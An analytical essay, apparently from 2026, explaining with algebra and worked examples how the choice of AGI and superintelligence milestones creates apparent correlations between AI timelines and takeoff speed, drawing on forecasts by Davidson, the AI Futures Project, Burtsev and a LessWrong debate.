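# How milestone definitions create correlation between AI timelines and takeoff speed

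## Timelines, takeoff and the milestones that measure them

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence usually include two numbers. The first is a timeline, the date by which the forecaster expects AI to reach some stated level. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. The second is a takeoff forecast, an estimate of how long AI will need to get from one level to a much higher one. "AGI in 2030, superintelligence two years later" gives both. Governments and companies can use the timeline to estimate how long they have to prepare, and the takeoff forecast to estimate how long they will have to react once takeoff begins.

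Timelines and takeoff durations both come from a trajectory, the path of AI capability over time that a forecaster has in mind or in a computer model. The forecaster marks milestones on this path, each with a threshold that defines when it counts as reached. An arrival date is the date on which the path crosses a threshold, and a takeoff duration is the time between crossing the thresholds for a start milestone and an end milestone. Two people can therefore agree on the entire trajectory and still publish different timelines and takeoff durations because they chose different milestones or thresholds.

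### The scales that carry the marks

Capability has no natural unit, so forecasters use a proxy. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms need only a tenth as many operations to get the same result, effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips. The quantities are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten, so four OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

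A second scale is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR made popular. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the time horizon of the company's best model at about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the doubling time at seven months up to the middle of 2024 and four months since. By July 2026, when he recorded the piece, the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and nobody could say exactly how far beyond it they were. He also warns against reading too much into the hours, because the tasks are tidy pieces of software, security and machine-learning work, and the humans who set the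 benchmark times were new to the code. Someone who knew the code well might need a tenth of the time in some cases.

Then there is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use it in a forecast simple enough to do by hand, and it shows how a date comes out of a trajectory and a mark. The three assume that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where AI can take over a leading company's coding. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19:

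months to the threshold = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. We can add a second milestone to the same line at an uplift of 5, purely for illustration, since nobody forecasts this one. The excess there is 4, which is two doublings away, so the line crosses it in June 2027. With 5 as the start milestone and 20 as the end milestone, takeoff lasts about eleven months. The same line therefore gives a takeoff duration and two possible timelines, depending on which milestone we choose.

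### Which milestones people use

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the classic definition of takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls both terms "very slippery". It is hard to say how "super" an intelligence has to be without naming a real-world feat it should manage. She would rather start measuring when AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and then count how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields make in each calendar year.

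Davidson sets both the start and the end of takeoff at lower levels of capability than Bostrom does. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. He thinks the larger disagreement about speed concerns this period, when AI is below human level but already has a huge impact. He knows of no very principled way to pick the two endpoints, and he calls his starting point "fairly arbitrary". At 5%, a single success such as automated driving might be enough to meet the threshold, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. The choice of endpoints makes a large difference to his own results. His median for the time from 20% to 100% is about three years, while his best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence, the period Bostrom uses, is less than one year.

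In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth rather than AI capability. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong to a forecasting group that marks more points than anyone else here. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a computer model that produces one trajectory per simulation, with these milestones among those along it:

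- Automated Coder (AC): AI that can replace all of a leading AI company's human coders.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that can fully automate AI research and development.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group sets the margin at twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

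The group measures takeoff from AC, the automation of coding, to ASI. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. AC probably comes some time before anything Bostrom would call human-level, so Lifland's figures are not comparable with a forecast that starts from AGI.

Besides the two ends of the takeoff, a forecaster has to decide which milestone's date to announce as the timeline. Practice differs here too:

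| Author | Start milestone | End milestone | What counts as "arrival" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Human-level AI, the start |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% of them | AGI, in effect the end |
| Christiano | World output completes a doubling within four years | World output first doubles within one year | Nothing; the rule needs no date for AGI |
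| AI Futures Project | AC | ASI | AC, the start, in August 2026; SAR, a later point, in November 2026 |

Davidson's end milestone is stricter than his definition of AGI, which is AI that could perform all cognitive tasks. The end milestone also requires enough computing power to run the copies that would replace everyone doing those tasks. The two are usually reached close together in time.

The last row matters for anyone who follows the forecasts from month to month. In August the group led with AC, for which the median dates were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Three months later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, led with SAR, and all of them now expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. SAR is the harder milestone, and in August Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of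 arriving before 2029. His forecast for the same milestone had therefore moved earlier by about a year or more, even though his two headline dates, "November 2027" and "2027", look almost the same.

### A fact about AI or a fact about the marks

Suppose a survey of a few dozen people finds that those who expect AI to arrive early also expect a fast takeoff. The correlation could reflect how AI development works. If AI turns out to be very good at speeding up AI research, for instance, a given milestone comes sooner and the next one follows more quickly. This is a real coupling, which remains when everyone uses the same milestones because one cause affects both the arrival date and the length of takeoff. The correlation could instead be a definitional artifact, produced by where people placed their milestones or which milestone they held fixed. In that case it would disappear if they all adopted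 the same ones.

In two footnotes to the same post, Cotra describes a real coupling between timelines and takeoff speed and an artifact of how milestones are defined. In the first, she fixes the start milestone at fully automated science and says that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect that milestone to arrive later. In the second, she writes that people whose timelines to AGI are only a year or two are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder version of AGI. Measuring from that milder start point exaggerates the length of the takeoff they expect, so the artifact pairs slow takeoffs with early dates instead of late ones. The two effects would partly cancel in a sample that contains both, so even a finding of no correlation would be hard to interpret.

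The sign of the artifact depends on whether arrival is the start or the end milestone of takeoff. An easier definition of arrival brings the date forward in both cases, but it makes takeoff longer when arrival is the start, as it is for Bostrom, and shorter when arrival is the end, as it is for Davidson. The same loosening of the word "AGI" can thus link early arrival to slow takeoff in one set of forecasts and to fast takeoff in another.

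### The dispute over whether AGI is already here

The autumn of 2026 gives little reason to hope that people will agree about a milestone once the system exists and they can try it.

On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He told reporters that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

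Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, disagreed in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

Brockman and Walsh were talking about the same model in the same week. Part of their disagreement is factual, since anyone with access to Astra can look for the tasks Walsh has in mind, which an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If someone found a dozen, Walsh would have his proof that AGI has not arrived, because his threshold is every human ability. Brockman would still have no reason to withdraw anything, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and a model can do that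 while failing at many things children do.

Test scores do not settle whether AGI has been achieved either. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. Even on a single benchmark, results can depend on the software used. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, goes further, arguing in Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge the claim against.

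Coding has a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic reports that its model Claude now writes 80% of the code the company merges. Wiblin treats this figure as impressive but limited, because writing code is only one part of AI research and a shrinking part of what the staff do. The figure also doesn't show how close AC is, because Lifland and colleagues' test for AC is whether the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In August, all three authors' median forecasts for AC were still more than a year away.

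Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029, compared with Brockman's date of about September 2026. In October Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI, which he defined as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, was two to three years away. The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) reported his remarks in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) and noted that his range in June had been three to five years.

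Suppose the two men agree about everything else, including that superintelligence will arrive at the end of 2030, a hypothetical date that neither has offered. Takeoff, measured from AGI to superintelligence, would then last a little over four years by Brockman's count and between one and two by Hassabis's. A survey would record Brockman as expecting early arrival and slow takeoff, and Hassabis as expecting later arrival and fast takeoff, even though they expect the same machines in the same years.

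## How moving a milestone changes the date and the duration together

Let A be the date of the start milestone, B the date of the end milestone and D the takeoff duration, so that D = B − A. In the example of Brockman and Hassabis, which is the simplest case, B stayed at the end of 2030 while A moved by a few years, so D changed by the same amount in the opposite direction. When both milestones move, the path bends, or a forecaster considers many possible paths, the correlation between date and duration can be positive, negative or zero.

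### One path, different marks

Suppose effective compute grows by one OOM every year. If the start milestone is 4 OOMs above today's level and the end milestone is 8 OOMs above it, A is 4 years away, B is 8 years away and D is 4 years. A forecaster with a less demanding definition of AGI might put the start at 2 OOMs and leave the end at 8, which makes A 2 years away and D 6 years. Another might keep the start at 4 OOMs but require a more capable superintelligence, at 10 OOMs, which makes B 10 years away and D also 6 years.

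Moving the start milestone a year later shortens D by exactly a year, and moving the end milestone a year later lengthens it by a year, whatever the shape of the path, because D depends only on the two dates. If the members of a panel agree about the path and the end milestone but disagree about where AGI begins, plotting their values of D against A gives a straight line sloping downwards, a correlation of −1. If they disagree only about the end milestone, and each gives its date as their timeline, the correlation between timeline and D is +1.

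The forecasts for Automated Coder contain a small real example. Lifland and colleagues give two values for the coding uplift at which AC arrives: 20 is Kokotajlo's estimate for the simple extrapolation, and 32 is the median in their full model. On Kokotajlo's line, where the excess of uplift over 1 doubles every five months, the gap between them is

5 × log₂(31 ÷ 19) ≈ 3.5 months

The higher threshold moves the AC date three and a half months later and shortens the takeoff from AC to ASI by the same amount.

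### Moving both milestones

Someone who is strict about what counts as AGI may also be strict about what counts as superintelligence, which raises both thresholds. If both rise by the same amount on the straight path, arrival is later but the duration does not change. For example, thresholds of 6 and 10 OOMs give A = 6 and D = 4, the same duration as before.

On an accelerating path the duration shrinks. Take the path

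t = 10(1 − e^(−x/4))

where x is the number of OOMs above today's level and t is the number of years until AI gets there. The first OOM takes 2.2 years, and each one after that takes about 22% less time than the one before, so that the fifth takes only 0.8 years. The path becomes vertical in year 10.

The opposite happens on a path that slows down, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, supplies one. Mikhail Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, puts capability on a scale from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the current research paradigm), with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. In the baseline case, where AI does nothing to speed up AI research, progress gets harder as the limit approaches, and the time needed to reach level x is

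T(x) = x ÷ (r(1 − x))

where r is the underlying rate of research progress. Burtsev sets r at 1/24 per year, to put AGI at 2050. The last row of the table raises both thresholds by 0.1, which is an addition to Burtsev's own figures.

| Path | Thresholds | A (years) | B (years) | D (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 and 8 OOMs | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Straight | 2 and 8 OOMs | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Straight | 4 and 10 OOMs | 4 | 10 | 6 |
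| Straight | 6 and 10 OOMs | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Accelerating | 4 and 8 OOMs | 6.32 | 8.65 | 2.33 |
| Accelerating | 6 and 10 OOMs | 7.77 | 9.18 | 1.41 |
| Slowing | 0.5 and 0.8 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Slowing | 0.6 and 0.9 | 36 | 216 | 180 |

The effect of raising both thresholds depends on the speed of progress at each one. If T(x) is the date at which the path reaches x, then T′(x) is the number of years each further unit takes at that point. Raising the start threshold a and the end threshold b by a small amount s adds s × T′(a) to the arrival date and s × (T′(b) − T′(a)) to the duration. The duration therefore shrinks if progress is faster at the end threshold than at the start, and grows if it is slower. Panel members who agree on an accelerating path, and differ only in how strictly they define both milestones, will therefore link early arrival with slow takeoff. If they agree on a slowing path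 instead, they will link early arrival with fast takeoff.

In these cases, quoting the end milestone's date instead of the start's does not flip the sign of the correlation between date and duration, though it can when only one milestone moves. On the accelerating path above, with thresholds 4 OOMs apart, D is always 63% of the time between A and year 10, so it falls as either A or B gets later.

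Whether the path accelerates or slows also determines which definition is more worth arguing about. On the accelerating path, moving the AGI threshold from 2 to 4 OOMs shifts A by 2.4 years, while moving the superintelligence threshold from 8 to 10 OOMs shifts B by only half a year. Anyone who expects acceleration therefore has more reason to pin down "AGI" than "superintelligence". On Burtsev's slowing path, the superintelligence definition matters more. Lowering the AGI threshold by 0.1 brings AGI's arrival forward by 8 years, while raising the superintelligence threshold by 0.1 delays superintelligence by 120 years.

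Whether progress looks straight or accelerating depends on the scale. Lifland and colleagues also track the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, and they treat it as rising by a constant number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At the current rate of about 15 points a year, progress on the index is a straight line. But they expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, so the same progress curves upwards when measured in doublings of the time horizon. If two strict forecasters each make both milestones "two steps harder", one counting in index points and the other in doublings, only the second will find that takeoff gets shorter. The rule for moving a single milestone does not depend on the scale, because it is stated in years.

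### How much the bend matters in published forecasts

The accelerating path above has the same form as one in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). *Timelines Forecast* estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, and much faster and cheaper. It accompanied AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a time horizon of 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to the doubling time staying constant and to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

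They also disagreed about the threshold, which makes their forecast a good test of the arithmetic. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 1.5 months, while Eli Lifland's was 10 years. At 2,000 working hours to the year, those are about 10 and 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. If the doubling time stays constant, the difference between the two thresholds is worth 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time, it is worth less than 8:

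45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) − 45 × (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 36.9 − 29.3 ≈ 7.6 months

(This covers only the growth of the time horizon. The full forecast adds other steps, including the speed-up that AI itself gives to research.)

The 45 in the formula is the number of months until the time horizon becomes infinite, which is the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, written by a computational physicist, objects that this date does not depend on the thresholds. Even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon a trillion years, the curve would reach the required horizon before the end of 2029. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

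Lifland expects a curve of this kind because AI should eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he added that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task probably takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. The critique questions whether this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long tasks than of short ones. More recent evidence favours Lifland, at least for software tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that on these tasks, each doubling of AI's time horizon is already easier than the last, since AI can keep noticing its mistakes and recovering from them.

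None of this shows how sharply the trend bends. Lifland pointed out in the interview that if each doubling needs 99% as much progress as the one before, growth is technically faster than exponential, but there are too few doublings for the difference to matter. If each doubling needs 1% less progress than the last, instead of 10% less, the gap between the two forecasters' thresholds is 25 months, almost the same as under exponential growth. Lifland now thinks there is about a 90% chance of some acceleration, but is very uncertain about how much.

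This uncertainty also affects the dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that the parameter for this bend could by itself move the date of AC in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project reports that replacing the accelerating trend with a plain exponential, while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings, delayed AC by five years, to 2034. So the quantity that determines how thresholds affect the duration is also one of the hardest to estimate. The project has since given more weight to coding uplift, partly because estimates of the threshold for AC vary much less on that scale.

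### Many possible futures

So far, people have placed the milestones at different points on the same path. A single forecaster usually fixes two milestones and varies the path, either by imagining many possible futures or by running a model thousands of times. A and B then differ from one future to the next.

Suppose a forecaster considers four equally likely futures. AGI arrives in 2030 or 2034, superintelligence arrives in 2040 or 2044, and the two dates are independent.

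| AGI (A) | Superintelligence (B) | Takeoff (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| 2030 | 2044 | 14 years |
| 2034 | 2040 | 6 years |
| 2034 | 2044 | 10 years |

In the forecaster's four futures, takeoff lasts 12 years on average when AGI comes early and 8 years when it comes late. When superintelligence comes early, takeoff lasts 8 years on average, and when it comes late, 12. The forecaster can therefore report from the same futures that early arrival goes with slow takeoff, if "arrival" means AGI, or with fast takeoff, if it means superintelligence.

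The general result takes two lines of algebra. The variance of a quantity, Var, is the square of its standard deviation and measures how widely it spreads. The covariance of two quantities, Cov, is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Substituting D = B − A gives

Cov(A, D) = Cov(A, B) − Var(A)

Cov(B, D) = Var(B) − Cov(A, B)

Subtracting the upper line from the lower one gives

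Cov(B, D) − Cov(A, D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B) = Var(D)

A variance cannot be negative, so the duration's covariance with the end date is never lower than its covariance with the start date. The two covariances can both be positive or both be negative, or the one with the start date can be negative and the one with the end date positive, as in the table. If a later start goes with a longer takeoff, a later end must too. Both covariances can be zero only if every future has the same takeoff duration.

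The sign of the correlation between A and D depends on how much later the forecaster would expect superintelligence if AGI came a year later than expected. If the answer is exactly a year, D has no linear relationship with A. If it is six months, each year's delay in A shortens D by six months, so later arrival goes with faster takeoff. If it is two years, later arrival goes with slower takeoff. In symbols, Cov(A, D) ÷ Var(A) = Cov(A, B) ÷ Var(A) − 1, where Cov(A, B) ÷ Var(A) is the expected delay in B for each year's delay in A.

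To get correlations, which run from −1 to +1, we also need the spreads. If A and B have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r with each other, then Var(D) is 2(1 − r) times the variance of either date, and

correlation of A with D = −√((1 − r) ÷ 2)

correlation of B with D = +√((1 − r) ÷ 2)

When r = 0, the two correlations are −0.71 and +0.71, as for the four futures in the table. Medical statisticians know the −0.71 well from comparing patients' first measurements with their later change, as *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) explains. Both correlations weaken as the two dates become more closely correlated, to ±0.5 when r = 0.5 and ±0.22 when r = 0.9.

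For AI milestones, r = 0 is an extreme case. Superintelligence cannot arrive before AGI if both words refer to levels on one rising path, so the two dates can be independent only if their ranges do not overlap. Equal spreads are also doubtful, because the further milestone is usually harder to date. With standard deviations of 5 years for A and 8 for B, and r = 0.9, the duration correlates with the start date at +0.53 and with the end date at +0.85. The wider spread of B has turned the negative correlation positive. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, give the general formula, which in the present notation, with k as the standard deviation of B divided by that of A, is

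correlation of A with D = (kr − 1) ÷ √(k² + 1 − 2kr)

The sign changes at kr = 1. A forecaster can therefore change the sign without intending any claim about takeoff, just by making the date of superintelligence more uncertain and leaving everything else about how the dates move together the same.

Perhaps the most natural assumption is that takeoff simply takes however long it takes, whenever it begins. Let D be independent of A, with standard deviations of 5 years for A and 2 years for D. The date of superintelligence is then the sum of two independent quantities, so its variance is 25 + 4 = 29 and its standard deviation is about 5.4 years. Its covariance with D is just the variance of D, 4, and the correlation is

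4 ÷ (5.4 × 2) ≈ 0.37

This forecaster believes that the start date and speed of takeoff are unrelated. But if we take the same forecasts and use the superintelligence date as the timeline, earlier arrival goes with faster takeoff.

### When one cause moves both numbers

A real coupling looks different in the arithmetic. Return to the straight path and keep the thresholds fixed, at a and b OOMs above today's level, but let the growth rate g be uncertain. Then

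A = a ÷ g

D = (b − a) ÷ g

Davidson uses the same reasoning in his Open Philanthropy report, where takeoff time is roughly distance divided by average speed. With thresholds at 4 and 8 OOMs, growth of 1 OOM a year puts AGI 4 years away, with a takeoff of 4 years. Both figures fall to 2 years at 2 OOMs a year and rise to 8 at half an OOM a year. The duration now rises and falls with both the start date and the end date, so the correlation is positive whichever date somebody quotes.

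Lifland expects the date and the duration to move together for essentially this reason. He told AXRP that much of his uncertainty is about how much capability each unit of input yields. If AI fully automates coding within a year, that suggests the step needed less computing power and algorithmic progress than he expected, and the steps from there to superintelligence probably need less too. In the formulas, g is then the product of how fast inputs grow and how much capability each unit yields, so uncertainty about either factor makes A and D vary in the same direction.

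The thresholds still affect the size of the relationship. Combining the two formulas gives

D = ((b − a) ÷ a) × A

With thresholds 4 and 8 OOMs away, each year that AGI comes earlier shortens the takeoff by one year. With thresholds of 2 and 8 it shortens the takeoff by three years, and with 6 and 10 by only eight months. The correlation is +1 in all three cases and has the same cause, but someone comparing the slopes might conclude that the coupling was more than four times as strong in one forecast as in another. The slope also changes as time passes. After two years of progress at 1 OOM a year, milestones that were 4 and 8 OOMs away are 2 and 6 away, and the slope has risen from 1 to 2 although nobody has changed their views. Proportions are safer to compare, since halving the time to AGI halves the length of the takeoff wherever the thresholds are.

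Proportions can also help to distinguish one cause from another. In Burtsev's baseline, the time to AGI is 1/r and the time from AGI to superintelligence is 3/r, so doubling the rate of research halves both, from 24 and 72 years to 12 and 36. Burtsev then leaves that rate alone and strengthens the feedback from AI to AI research, with the thresholds still at 0.5 and 0.8:

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
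|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Both columns fall, as they do when only the rate changes, but the takeoff falls much faster. With feedback of strength 3, AGI is 13 years away and the takeoff lasts 12 years. Doubling the research rate instead puts AGI 12 years away, with a takeoff of 36 years. Feedback shortens the takeoff more because it has longer to compound before superintelligence than before AGI. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the real strength of the feedback, so Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour. They still show that "AGI in about 12 years" is compatible with very different takeoffs, even when everybody uses the same thresholds.

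The link between date and duration weakens when several causes vary at once. Burtsev compares three ways of organising AI research. Global competition, which involves the most effort, reaches AGI first, after 9.0 years, and superintelligence 4.5 years later. An open ecosystem, in which laboratories readily learn from one another, takes 9.8 years to reach AGI but only 2.8 more to reach superintelligence.

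The AI Futures Project found a moderate link between an earlier superhuman coder and a faster takeoff in its own simulations. It looked at how quickly AI research accelerates once AI has taken it over, counting only improvements in the AI's judgement about what to research. This acceleration was at least as strong as in the typical run of the older AI 2027 model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after that milestone, which is a common cause of the kind Lifland described. But the group also assumed that the speeds at which coding skill and research judgement improve are correlated, so part of the result reflects that assumption.

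Kokotajlo, who works on the same model, is not sure the sign of the correlation is right. He argues that if AGI takes a long time to arrive, a huge amount of computing power will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to reach the threshold will probably waste a lot of it. Takeoff could then be extremely fast because there would be so much room to improve. This would also be a real correlation, but between late arrival and fast takeoff.

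### Why zero is not a neutral baseline

Zero correlation cannot serve as a general baseline for judging whether timelines and takeoff are connected. If takeoffs vary in length, the identities above imply that D cannot have zero correlation with both A and B. A claim that D is uncorrelated with arrival is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which milestone counts as arrival.

It is more plausible to treat the start date as independent of the takeoff's duration, because a takeoff that has not begun cannot affect when it begins. If progress came in independent stretches, each with its own delays, the time remaining after the start milestone would be unrelated to the date we reached it, wherever we put that milestone. On this view the right baseline is zero for A and positive for B, such as the 0.37 in the earlier example.

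But treating the stretches as independent is itself an assumption about AI, and probably a false one. Slow growth in computing power or a shortage of good ideas would probably continue past whatever point is labelled AGI. The date of superintelligence also doesn't always depend on the date of AGI. Burtsev considers a case in which superintelligence has to wait for data centres and power stations that take years to build. If construction follows its own schedule, a software breakthrough that brings AGI forward by a year doesn't change the date of superintelligence, so the takeoff lasts a year longer. In that case, the natural baseline is closer to unrelated dates, which give correlations of −0.71 for A and +0.71 for B when the spreads are equal.

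A forecaster might also date superintelligence first and then separately estimate how long before it AGI will arrive. This makes D independent of B, but if the standard deviations are 5 years for B and 2 for D, D has a correlation of −0.37 with A. For a forecaster who dates AGI first and estimates the duration separately, D is instead independent of A and correlated with B. Both would say that timing and speed are unrelated, because they measure timing by different milestones.

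Using the midpoint between A and B would avoid favouring either end, but the covariance of D with the midpoint is half of Var(B) − Var(A), which is zero only if the forecaster considers the two dates equally uncertain. A reported correlation of −0.3 between the AGI date and the takeoff duration is therefore weaker than expected if the two dates are unrelated and equally spread, but it is evidence of a link between late arrival and fast takeoff if the stretches of progress are independent. Readers need the spreads of both dates and the correlation between them to distinguish these cases, and they can't get either from a forecast that gives only a median arrival date and a median takeoff duration.

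## Whether gradual takeoff means earlier AGI, and which milestone is held fixed

According to one well-known argument, a gradual takeoff makes AGI come sooner. Paul Christiano has made it in writing, and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, made it at a conference in London. Francis Rhys Ward credits both and explains the reasoning in *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2022. Commenters disagreed about what the gradual and sudden worlds are supposed to have in common.

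### Useful AI before AGI

Ward prefers "gradual" and "sudden" to "slow" and "fast", because people confuse a slow takeoff with a long timeline. He distinguishes the two using Christiano's rule about doublings of world output, or the same rule applied to AI capability.

In a gradual takeoff, AI becomes useful well before AGI. It does some of the research, attracts money, talent and chips, and takes over other jobs, which frees more people to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI is of little use until it crosses some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself, so researchers have to get nearly all the way to AGI without its help. If AGI is equally hard to build in both cases, it arrives earlier in the gradual takeoff.

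Ward also gives a geometric version, which he credits to Rob Kirk. On a graph of AI research speed over time, the area under the curve is the progress made so far. Reaching AGI takes roughly the same area in both worlds, and the gradual curve rises earlier, so it reaches that area sooner. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that, paradoxically, a "slow takeoff" is in some sense bound to be faster than a "fast" one, because its curve is higher at every point.

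But whether the gradual curve is higher at every point depends on how we line up the two curves. Someone who expects gradual progress because each improvement is hard would start the gradual curve shortly before the sudden jump and have it reach the top years later. Both drawings are valid. The one with the gradual curve higher throughout assumes that AGI is equally difficult in both worlds, while the other assumes that AI starts to matter at about the same date in both.

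### What the commenters objected to

Ward's original title was "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", and he qualified the claim with "all else being equal". One commenter pointed out that one person can expect an explosive takeoff next week, and another a gradual one between 2150 and 2200, without either contradicting themselves. Two such worlds differ in many ways, so it isn't clear what "all else" covers. It might mean total research effort, human research effort, or how people decide where to put resources.

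If the total effort is the same in both worlds, including the work done by AI, early AI cannot speed up research and the argument fails. If only the human effort is the same, AI's own work counts, but the extra researchers it attracts do not. Ward agreed to change the title and wording, so the claim now compares only worlds in which AGI is equally difficult.

Another commenter thought that assuming equal difficulty was still not enough to show that gradual takeoff means earlier AGI. Ward starts with AGI arriving Y years from now in both worlds, then lets early AI bring that date forward in the gradual world. The commenter instead starts with AI that is half as difficult as AGI arriving in year Y in both worlds. In the sudden world, AGI follows at once. In the gradual world, it would follow at 1.5Y without AI's help. The commenter then supposes that this help brings half-difficulty AI forward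 to 0.5Y and AGI to 1.25Y, which is still later than AGI arrives in the sudden world.

The commenter's numbers need correcting, because they imply that AI's help slows the later research. The second half of the work takes 0.5Y without that help and 0.75Y with it. If it still took 0.5Y, AGI would arrive in year Y in both worlds. The reversal does work with a weaker speed-up. If half-difficulty AI is brought forward only to 0.9Y and the second half shrinks to 0.4Y, AGI arrives at 1.3Y, compared with Y in the sudden world. Without help from early AI, AGI would arrive 0.5Y later in the gradual world than in the sudden one, so it arrives earlier only if that help saves more than 0.5Y.

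Stefan Schubert offered a different counterexample. If AGI arrives tomorrow, takeoff must be sudden, because there is no time left for a gradual one. Another commenter replied, and Ward agreed, that this compares two levels of difficulty, because we already know enough to build AGI if it arrives tomorrow but not if takeoff will be gradual.

The answer is fair, but it makes the claim less useful to a forecaster, who doesn't know how difficult AGI is. Some of the futures a forecaster considers have easy AGI that arrives soon and suddenly, and others have hard AGI that arrives late after a long build-up. Ward recognises both combinations. He thinks people who expect a gradual takeoff and long timelines probably believe that marginal improvements are hard, and he thinks a sudden takeoff soon would follow from a low threshold for explosive growth. Early arrival can therefore be correlated with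 sudden takeoff across the forecaster's range of futures, even if Ward is right at each level of difficulty.

One commenter proposed rewording the claim as "faster growth before takeoff means shorter timelines", which is obviously true. Another agreed, and complained that the original switches between a trivial reading and a more interesting one that may be false. A separate comment raised an empirical objection, that gradual takeoff doesn't bring AGI earlier if research in a world with sudden takeoff already has all the resources it can use. In 2022 the speed-up from early AI was largely a prediction, but by August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled the speed of software engineers. Research as a whole presumably speeds up less than coding, since experiments also need computing power.

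### A toy case in which the sign flips

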